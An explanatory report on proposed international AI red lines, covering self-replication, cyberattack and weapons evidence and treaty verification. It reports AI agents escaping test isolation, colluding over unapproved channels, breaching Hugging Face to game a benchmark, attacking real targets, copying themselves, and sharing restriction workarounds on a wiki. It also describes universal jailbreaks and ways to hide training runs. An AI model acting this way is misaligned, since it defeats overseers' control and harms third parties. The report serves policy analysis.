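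Llama copied itself in 5 of 10 trials and Qwen in 9. Neither model refused. In three trials Llama did not work out what copying itself would involve, and in another failed trial a system shut down its own model by mistake. With so few trials, these success rates are rough estimates, and the 95% confidence interval for Llama's runs from about 19% to 81%.

The team also staged two other scenarios. In one, they added code that told the system to copy itself whenever someone tried to shut it down, and a copy survived the shutdown. In the other, they told the system to pass the instruction on to its copy, and it did. Both show that the models were capable of these actions, but they were following instructions people had written. The same group later extended its tests to thirty models from eight families, in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*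 (2025).

The replies mostly accepted the result but disputed its importance. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a post on LessWrong, describes the task as rather trivial because the model only had to copy files, start a program and check for errors. The task also fell short of METR's standard for autonomous replication, which requires a model to earn money and buy more computing power with it. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, thought the experiment showed that current systems can take actions that would put them beyond human control, but saw no major evidence yet that they have the volition to do so.

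AISI's tests come closer to METR's standard. They include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. In early 2023 the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tests, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep access to them. AISI judged that the models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete all the steps in sequence without anyone noticing.

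Two studies from 2026 combined replication with hacking. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at the non-profit Palisade Research told AI agents to break into another computer and set up a working copy of a model there. The models from Anthropic and OpenAI run on their companies' servers and couldn't copy themselves, so they copied an open Qwen model. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model small enough to run on a single high-end chip, copied itself.

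| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The last column is a rate calculated from the first four, with refusals counted as failures. Which rate matters depends on the red line. A model that refuses is still able to replicate, so a ban on the ability to replicate should use the higher rate.

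In another experiment, Qwen3.6-27B spread through a chain of machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave it one instruction at the start, and it reached the third new machine in 2 hours and 41 minutes. They had made the targets easy to break into, with a single known type of weakness and no other defences. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes outside experts who worried less about AI getting out of control on its own than about criminals using such agents.

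In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a worm, a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to the next. Their worm used an open model to plan a separate attack on each machine. They released it 15 times, for seven days each, on a larger and more varied network, which was isolated and had 33 machines with common real-world weaknesses. On average it spread to 20.4 machines (61.8%). Because the worm ran its model on the machines it had captured, no company could have cut off its access to the model.

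The campaign's wording forbids developing and deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". In all these experiments, the researchers had told the system to replicate, so every copy was arguably authorised. But the line concerns what a system can do, and a model that can copy itself on request could also do so unasked if it had a reason to. On that reading, AI systems have crossed the line, at least where the target is poorly defended.

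It is less clear whether models would try to replicate themselves without being asked. AISI had seen no evidence of spontaneous attempts by late 2025. Air and colleagues cite two earlier experiments that came closer to showing spontaneous replication. In one, more than half of the tested models tried to replicate under operational pressure. In the other, frontier models sometimes tried to copy themselves elsewhere after learning that they would be replaced. The researchers designed both situations to tempt the models, so these results do not contradict AISI's.

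The self-improvement half of the line is much weaker. As with the Beijing line, a company's own engineers could apparently authorise the work, which would exempt most of the AI-driven improvement of AI inside companies, however fast that improvement is.

### Cyberattacks

The cyber line forbids the "uncontrolled release" of agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure. The FAQ lists the minimum this covers: mass social engineering (tricking people into giving up their passwords) by novices using AI, complete attacks on well-defended infrastructure without human help, and finding and exploiting unknown flaws in a way that "systematically outpaces" repairs.

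AI models have quickly become better at carrying out complete attacks. In December 2025 AISI reported that models still struggled with realistic multi-stage attacks. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which AISI thought would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to a summary of AISI's results in AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks. But success against a simulated office network does not show that a model could successfully attack a power grid, and the FAQ specifies "hardened" targets.

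OpenAI's threshold for Critical cyber capability is closer to the FAQ's wording. *Path to Astra* explains that a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal. GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI (2026) has placed at this level, and the company has released it to the public.

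OpenAI evidently doesn't regard its release of Astra as uncontrolled. Whether it was depends on how much protection "controlled" requires, which the FAQ doesn't specify. The FAQ also cites OpenAI's promised halt at the Critical level as an example of a red line already in operation. Astra reached that level, and OpenAI still released it to the public, with safeguards. The release is consistent with OpenAI's policy, but most people wouldn't expect it to happen at a red line.

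Anthropic was more restrictive with Mythos Preview, giving it only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software in a programme called Project Glasswing. In June 2026 the research institute Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. Epoch was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws in practice. The FAQ's third clause requires both finding and exploiting them.

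By mid-November 2026, people had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. VulnCheck also reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the 5,083 flaws.

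A backlog of this size can exist even when repairs are keeping up with reports. If people report 1,000 flaws a month and each takes five months to fix, then after five months the maintainers fix 1,000 a month, as many as come in, but 5,000 are always waiting. A ledger only five months old would show hardly any repairs. To find out whether discovery "systematically" outpaces repair, a regulator would need to check whether the backlog keeps growing.

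The clause also concerns exploitation, but defenders found the flaws in Anthropic's ledger. VulnCheck found that the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, but the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled, since 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400 and 1.4% of the 2025 total is fewer than 700.

The strongest evidence that AI systems have crossed the cyber line comes from open models, which nobody controls after release. In the experiment by Guan and colleagues, the worm read published warnings about three flaws that had become public only after its model was trained, and then exploited them. Organisations often take months to install a repair, so a worm that acts within days could attack many of them first. However, the test network was not critical infrastructure, and the researchers had planted its weaknesses. Whether the experiment crossed the line depends on the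 meaning of "uncontrolled", "hardened" and "systematically", which negotiators have not yet defined.

### Weapons of mass destruction

The campaign's example red line would forbid deploying AI systems that "facilitate the development" of weapons of mass destruction. The best direct evidence on whether AI systems already do this is a controlled comparison in AISI's December report. People without a scientific background tried to write a plan for a laboratory procedure involving viruses, some with frontier models and some with only the internet. Those with the models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

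The 4.7 figure multiplies the odds of success, not the probability, so the change in success rate depends on how many of the internet group succeeded. If 10% had, their odds would be 10 to 90, or 0.11. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 0.52, which is a success rate of about 34%. If half had succeeded, the rate would rise to about 82%. Either would be a large improvement, but only in the written plan. A novice would still have to carry it out, and completing a laboratory procedure is far from building a weapon. Models may also help with the lab work, since AISI found them up to 90% better than human experts at helping people fix problems with their experiments.

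The tests measured what models can do, whereas the line concerns deployed systems, which have safeguards. But AISI has found a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of harmful request, in every system it has tested. Finding one is getting harder, at least for biological misuse, where the expert time needed rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two leading models released six months apart.

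If "facilitate" means giving novices measurable help with a relevant step, then deployed systems had crossed this line by 2025, at least whenever their safeguards failed. If it means enabling someone to build a weapon they otherwise couldn't, these results don't show that any system has crossed it. The FAQ's additional ban on systems that "violate" the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions doesn't settle which meaning applies, because the conventions bind states, not software. The organisation that polices the chemical weapons ban began compiling a list of AI misuse risks in March 2026, which could eventually help negotiators write a clearer definition.

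### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI lost control of some of its models during a test of their hacking ability. The models had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's products and ran on computers that the company had meant to isolate from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the isolation, exchanged messages through an unapproved channel, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

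The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also downloaded four private code repositories and read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

Their aim was apparently just to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from those 198. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the grader would require more, so the break-in didn't improve their scores. Some agents recognised that the attack was unethical and refused to join in. Another had doubts but continued after a fellow agent told it to go ahead.

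OpenAI was slow to notice what its agents were doing. An internal team had seen an agent with forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand its significance. The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and the company connected it to the breach the next day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists this delay among the main findings. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

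Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its test runs and found three incidents, the first of the four described earlier. Unlike OpenAI's models, the models involved did not have to escape. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three models responded to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but convinced itself otherwise. A newer research model concluded that the target was real and stopped. None of them tried to copy itself out of the test.

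In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to both. The faults it identified in the models were motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

The British test of Mythos 5 mentioned earlier was part of a larger incident in late July, which AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* (2026). In 10 of 122 runs, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to a passage quoted in Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI states in its technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), that the attempts failed and harmed nobody, as far as it knows.

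The Hugging Face breach is probably the clearest known case of AI agents escaping human control, but it is hard to say which of the campaign's lines it crossed. The cyber line covers only the release of a system, and OpenAI had not released the main model. The self-replication line covers systems copying or improving themselves, which the agents were not trying to do. The Beijing line on cyberattacks fits better because it applies to unreleased systems too.

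Of the campaign's ten examples, the termination principle comes closest to having been crossed. It forbids developing systems that "cannot be immediately terminated" if people lose meaningful control of them. OpenAI could not stop the agents before it noticed the problem. It began stopping the test runs on the day of the alert, eight days after the agents entered the production systems and 54 days after the first unintended internet access on 26 May. The agents crossed this line if "immediately" runs from the loss of control, but not if it runs from the decision to stop them.

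Open models pose a different problem for the same line, because people can switch off the copies on their own computers but nobody can switch off all of them. If the line requires someone to be able to switch off all copies, every powerful open model crosses it from the day of its release.

### Banning what already exists

A ban on a particular use of AI can still work after people have used AI that way. Legislators ban fraud because people commit it, and a ban on AI impersonation would work the same way. States can also ban weapons they already own. When the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, its members had large stockpiles. The convention's inspectors have since overseen the destruction of all the stockpiles that states declared, more than 72,000 tonnes.

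A ban on an ability is harder to apply once models already have it. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, as OpenAI did when it quarantined its research model after the breach. But Qwen3.6-27B is already on computers around the world, and no treaty could retrieve every copy. Negotiators could exempt existing models, but then the developer of a new model with the same abilities would reasonably object to being treated differently.

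Companies or governments could also raise a line whenever a model reaches it, but then the line would never stop anything. Anthropic and OpenAI have already done something like this for self-replication. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic removed it from its capability thresholds in 2026, and that OpenAI moved it to a category that no longer affects releases.

A better argument for raising this particular line is that the original was too low. If governments had enforced the campaign's wording in December 2024, they would have had to ban two freely available models for being able to copy files and start a program. A more sensible line might forbid systems that can spread to computers with up-to-date defences and keep their copies running while people try to remove them. AISI found in 2025 that models were weakest at these later stages of replication. But negotiators would have to allow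 for rapid progress, since the success rate of Anthropic's models in the Palisade experiment rose from 6% to 81% between releases nine months apart.

Crossing a line can also strengthen the case for enforcing one. OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot" and paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to deploy. At the end of August, its largest planned run was still on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. These were short conditional halts, and each company decided for itself when to resume.

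## How could states check that others keep to the lines?

A state that signs a ban on dangerous AI will want to check that its rivals comply. Its inspectors will have to look at different things depending on whether the ban covers conduct, a property of a model, or the training of new models.

| What the line forbids | Example | What an inspector has to see | Available checks | What the checks miss |
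|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct (use prohibition) | Letting AI order a nuclear launch | How an organisation uses its systems | Witnesses, contracts, records, espionage | Secret uses, and software changes that leave equipment looking the same |
| A property of a model (behaviour prohibition) | Being able to self-replicate | The model itself | Tests with access to the model | Models that nobody has declared, and abilities that the tests fail to bring out |
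| Training (development ban) | Training above a compute limit | Chips, and what they are doing | Satellites, chip registers, power meters, inspectors | Small or scattered clusters, and progress that needs little computation |

Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, group the methods differently, into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They think the three complement each other but are not equally mature, and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research and testing.

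### Conduct

Bans on particular uses of AI are easiest to check when outsiders can see the breach. A foreign embassy could talk to a company's chatbot to find out whether it pretends to be human. Outsiders can also see surveillance cameras in public and read what residents tell journalists, but neither proves that the software behind a particular camera recognises faces.

Nuclear command is much harder to check. Launch procedures are among a state's best-kept secrets, and an inspector who learned enough to rule out a role for AI might also learn how to disrupt a launch. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, takes this problem from Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is so rare because the access that reassures one state can expose weaknesses in the other that the first could exploit in a later war. Governments would have to rely mostly on declarations and espionage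 to check this line. That may be tolerable, since few leaders are likely to want a machine to make the decision to launch for them.

Armed forces have more reason to cheat on autonomous weapons. A drone that waits for an operator's approval looks like one that does not, and a software update can remove the wait. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) rates how well states could verify various agreements. It rates verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons as very limited today and still limited after five years of serious effort. It judges that nobody can verify rules on computation in data centres today, but that states could after the same five years. That forecast allows for fast progress in algorithms and for training spread over many small sites.

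### Properties of a model

To check a behaviour prohibition, inspectors have to test the model, but both sides have secrets to protect. A developer will not give a rival its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with a copy has the model. The inspectors will not reveal their tests in advance, because the developer could train the model to pass them. Some tests, such as those on making pathogens, also contain dangerous information. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre whose equipment both sides have verified, which could run the tests without exposing either side's secrets.

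Inspectors also need to know that the model they tested is the one the company uses. A computer can calculate a short fingerprint from a model's file, and changing even one of the weights changes the fingerprint. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies the same idea to a whole data centre. A device on the data centre's connection to the outside world would record a timestamped fingerprint of all the traffic. If inspectors later asked, the operator would have to show that the work it had declared matched that traffic. The design is still schematic, and it deliberately does not address undeclared chips.

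Open models avoid most of these difficulties because any government can download and test them. Closed models are harder to check, and a test that finds no problems proves fairly little even when the developer cooperates. The biggest problem is that inspectors can test only the models they know about, so a state with a dangerous model could show them a different one.

### Counting chips

A halt on large training runs is easier to verify than a ban on particular abilities. Large runs need thousands of expensive chips, a building to house them and a lot of electricity, while a forbidden ability leaves no physical sign and shows only when someone tests for it.

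The most detailed plan for such a halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants nobody to develop superintelligence until people can do so safely. The plan limits how much computation goes into AI systems, as a proxy for what they can do. Scher and colleagues would rather limit abilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it. They also think it is much easier to check that nobody is creating a new AI than that an existing one is not doing dangerous work.

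Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, less than the 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> used to train DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of late 2024. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need none. The draft also bans using more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to further train an existing model.

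To enforce this, states would have to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private individual owns that many. The number follows from the training limit. An H100 running at a realistic speed performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so 16 of them would need

10<sup>24</sup> / (16 × 10<sup>15</sup>) ≈ 63 million seconds, or two years,

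to reach the limit. A cheat with an undeclared cluster of that size would fall behind long before finishing.

| Size of cluster, in H100s | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | MIRI's target for finding all such clusters | Usefulness of satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | High |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Some |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | None |
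| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | None |

For the smaller clusters, Scher and colleagues rely on sales records, whistleblowers and black-market monitoring. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML builds all the machines that print the most advanced circuits, and Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each type of export-controlled nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

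Inspectors at a declared site also have to distinguish forbidden training from ordinary use of finished models. During training, the chips repeat a cycle about once a second in which they calculate, which draws a lot of power, and then exchange results, which draws less. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes how a power meter outside the operator's control could detect this cycle even when its timing drifts. In simulations, the method caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

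They then tried eight ways of hiding a run. Only one, drastically varying the amount of work in each step, defeated the method. In its strongest form, it hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but over a full day the meter still caught at least 87% of such runs. It also made learning less efficient, so in small-scale tests the operator needed 93% to 267% more computation for the same result. These results are encouraging for such a simple device, but the power data came from a model rather than a real data centre, and other machines with a similar cycle would also set off the meter.

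None of this equipment is ready to use. The survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, by David (in Somerville) (2026), a blogger who stresses that he is not an expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. MIRI's draft similarly requires operators to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors cannot verify. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful, because they think physical access to data centres can often make up for missing technology. Either way, a halt would stop more of the permitted work if the checks were poor.

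Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI and America's lead in the field, hurt industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They think a race to superintelligence would carry a greater risk of such abuse and be more dangerous overall. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet.

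### When fewer chips are enough

Counting chips becomes less useful as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, training that takes 100,000 chips today would take 10,000 in about two years, 1,000 in four and 100 in six, by which time satellites would be useless for finding them.

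GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, according to Belfield. After three years of threefold gains, an equally capable model would need only

2 × 10<sup>25</sup> / 3<sup>3</sup> ≈ 7.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

That much computation is below the level MIRI would ban, and 1,000 H100 chips could do it in about nine days. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold.

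Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined which checks would fail first as violations require fewer chips. They distinguish between stopping misuse of monitored chips, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. Even if a violation requires few chips, inspectors can still watch the monitored ones and follow each new one from the factory. But smaller hidden clusters are harder to find, because the buildings that house them look more ordinary and there are many more buildings to search. *How to Catch a GPU*, their paper, compares eight proposals and finds that they gave this problem less attention than monitoring known sites.

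Training spread over many small sites creates the same difficulty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that whistleblowers and custody records for chips could still work in that case. For large sites, it borrows a practice from nuclear inspectors, who check a building's design during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms.

MIRI proposes to prevent efficiency gains by banning the research that produces them, along with work on better AI chips. Checking that ban would mean interviewing researchers, tracking their employment and placing American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But they concede that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. A halt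 would therefore depend on checking people, which is more intrusive and less reliable than checking buildings.

As training needs less compute, dangerous models become easier to hide, whichever agreement forbids them. Efficiency gains are therefore a good reason to doubt that a halt would stay verifiable for decades, but not a reason to prefer red lines. Chip checks also do nothing about models that already exist, such as the open model that copied itself across four countries.

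### A secret model

Suppose two rival states have accepted the Beijing line on cyberattacks, and one of them secretly trains a model that can attack well-defended networks on its own. The model stays in a government laboratory, so the other state has no product to test and has to find traces of how the model was made.

The laboratory could probably get the chips it needs. Koopmanschap and Barten used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but could locate the buildings that house only 15% of the total. Outsiders don't know who owns hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Ten thousand H100s would be enough to complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in four months.

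A cluster of that size draws about 10 megawatts, roughly the smallest load that satellites can reliably find. The laboratory could try to hide it by splitting it between several buildings or putting the chips in the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that satellites would be more likely to catch an underwater project during construction or maintenance if they watched shipyards and cable-laying vessels. The easiest hiding place may be a known military data centre. MIRI's draft would allow less physical access at sensitive sites, presumably because armed forces would not accept more.

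The people involved are a better source. If each independently had a 1% chance per year of telling someone abroad, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 1 − 0.99<sup>n</sup> for n people, or 18% for 20 people, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. The 1% is invented, and in a police state the true figure could be far lower. To make disclosure more likely, MIRI's draft would void confidentiality agreements that prevent it and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Staff can also give a project away without saying anything. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that they were working on a bomb.

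The model's own actions might also expose it. Outsiders learned about one of OpenAI's unreleased models because it had attacked Hugging Face. Such discoveries depend on luck, and companies do not always report them. In June 2026, OpenAI agents that were only supposed to read the internet found a way to write to an obscure German wiki, where they shared answers and ways around their restrictions in some 18,000 posts. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, outside researchers made this public. They found that OpenAI had known about it, and that the agents' activity had plummeted a day after the company found out. OpenAI then acknowledged the incident and said it was working on rules for when to share such cases.

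A government would presumably be even slower to report an accident in a secret laboratory. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a regular channel for the two countries to consult after incidents, modelled partly on their militaries' talks on safety at sea. Such a channel could keep an accident from looking like an attack, but it would be unlikely to uncover a programme that one side wanted to hide.

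A rival that became suspicious enough could ask for an inspection. MIRI's draft gives inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours of the order, up to 20 times a year in each country. But the order needs the consent of every member of the coalition's Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own laboratory, although refusing would look suspicious. A day is also long enough to hide a model. One with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. Guards may search everyone who leaves, but they would have to be very thorough to find the card.

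So the rival would most likely learn about the model from its chips or its staff, and would get to test it last, if at all. This is a problem for a treaty that only prohibits certain behaviours, since a hidden data centre would not breach it. Such a treaty would work much better if states also had to declare their large clusters or training runs. Daley examines an agreement of this kind in which the United States and China declare training runs above a threshold and let each other monitor them, but neither has to stop. He considers it plausible as long as neither side expects a brief lead to become permanent. A state that did expect this would have little reason to warn the other.

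### What earlier treaties could check

The Biological Weapons Convention shows how a ban without inspectors can fail. The Soviet Union was a leading member when the convention took effect in 1975, but it was expanding a secret germ weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed bad meat. The West got its first detailed account of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989. The leak and the defection eventually exposed the programme, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect.

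This is perhaps the closest precedent for prohibiting a behaviour, because the same laboratory can make vaccines or weapons, just as the same model can find software flaws to repair or exploit them. The analogy fails for frontier training, at least for now, because a cluster of 100,000 chips does not fit into an ordinary factory as a germ laboratory does.

The Chemical Weapons Convention does have inspectors, who oversaw the destruction of 72,000 tonnes of weapons. Members also declared 97 production sites and have since destroyed most of them under supervision. Any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another's territory, and MIRI based its own version on this right. No member used it in the convention's first 25 years. The inspectors also didn't catch everything. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over its declared weapons, but international investigators found that its air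 force used sarin in 2017.

Compliance is harder to check for AI models than for chemical weapons. Burning a tonne of nerve agent destroys it, whereas deleting a model leaves any other copies intact. A laboratory can also identify sarin from a small sample, but no comparable test can establish what a model can do.

Nuclear safeguards are the usual model for AI verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 facilities with 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to figures collected by Scher and colleagues. Its inspectors mainly account for uranium and plutonium, and AI inspectors could count chips in a similar way, so the precedent suits a limit on training much better than a prohibition on behaviour. But the IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and that figure hardly changes, while the computation needed for a dangerous model keeps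 falling. Hidden sites have also been the weak point of nuclear safeguards. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while the agency inspected its declared facilities. In 1997 the agency adopted a protocol that lets inspectors look for undeclared material in countries that accept it.

Governments also have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven, because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements and that neither came from technical experts. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. AI negotiators could end up with a similar compromise that bans only what outsiders can see and leaves out what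 happens inside a laboratory.

### Outside access today

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. It would grow out of the existing network of government AI institutes, align national rules and later test inspections of data centres. Countries without certified rules could not import the most advanced chips, which would give them a strong reason to join. The threat is weaker against China, which has begun to make its own AI chips. Belfield also accepts that big efficiency gains or training spread over many sites would undermine the plan. MIRI's draft has a technical body with similar tasks, but gives the United States and China each a veto over its decisions.

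China was not a founding member of the network. The network's institutes, including Britain's AISI, largely depend on companies to provide models voluntarily, so they would not learn about a secret model this way.

Outside assessors who work inside the companies have a better chance. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators station in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

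Assessors with such access could notice a dangerous model before its release, which satellites cannot do. But a company can stop inviting assessors, whereas bank examiners have a regulator's backing. Neither arrangement covers government laboratories. A Chinese official would have little reason to trust a report by an American non-profit that an American company had edited, however lightly. MIRI's embedded auditors would come from both governments, which would solve the trust problem but expose far more secrets.

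At the end of September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a one-page accord at the White House that calls for strong internal controls and outside auditors. The companies are to hire these auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) reports that the accord names no consequences for a company that ignores it.

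## Which red lines have governments accepted?

Governments have accepted several red lines on what people may do with AI, but hardly any on what AI systems may do. This table compares the campaign's ten examples with the strongest commitment that any group of governments had made by early December 2026.

| Example | Strongest commitment | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command and control | The American and Chinese presidents affirmed in 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons | No |
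| Lethal autonomous weapons | Many governments want a ban, but no treaty contains one | No |
| Mass surveillance | UNESCO's members oppose it, and EU law bans social scoring and most live face recognition by police | In the EU |
| Human impersonation | Since August 2026, EU law has required chatbots to disclose that they are AI | In the EU |
| Children's safety | Since December 2026, an EU ban has covered AI-generated child sexual abuse material | In the EU |
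| Superhuman persuasion | EU law bans manipulative AI that causes significant harm, however skilled it is | In the EU |
| Malicious cyber use | None on the release of AI agents | No |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Treaties ban biological and chemical weapons, but not AI systems that could help make them | For the weapons only |
| Autonomous self-replication | None | No |
| Termination principle | From December 2027, EU law will require a way to stop "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants | Not yet |

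### How binding the existing bans are

The organisers cite several of these commitments on the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* website as evidence that governments already have a basis for agreeing on red lines. They are right, but they overstate the strength of some of the commitments.

According to the website, all 193 member states of UNESCO called for a ban on social scoring and mass surveillance. Their 2021 Recommendation states that AI systems should not be used for either purpose, but UNESCO recommendations are not legally binding, and a state that ignores one faces no penalty. The United States was not one of the 193 because it had left UNESCO in 2018. It rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again on 31 December 2026, the same day as the Call's deadline.

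The EU's AI Act is much stronger. Since February 2025 it has banned eight practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation and the untargeted collection of face images from the internet to build recognition databases. A company that breaks one of these bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A further ban, on "nudification" apps that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*.

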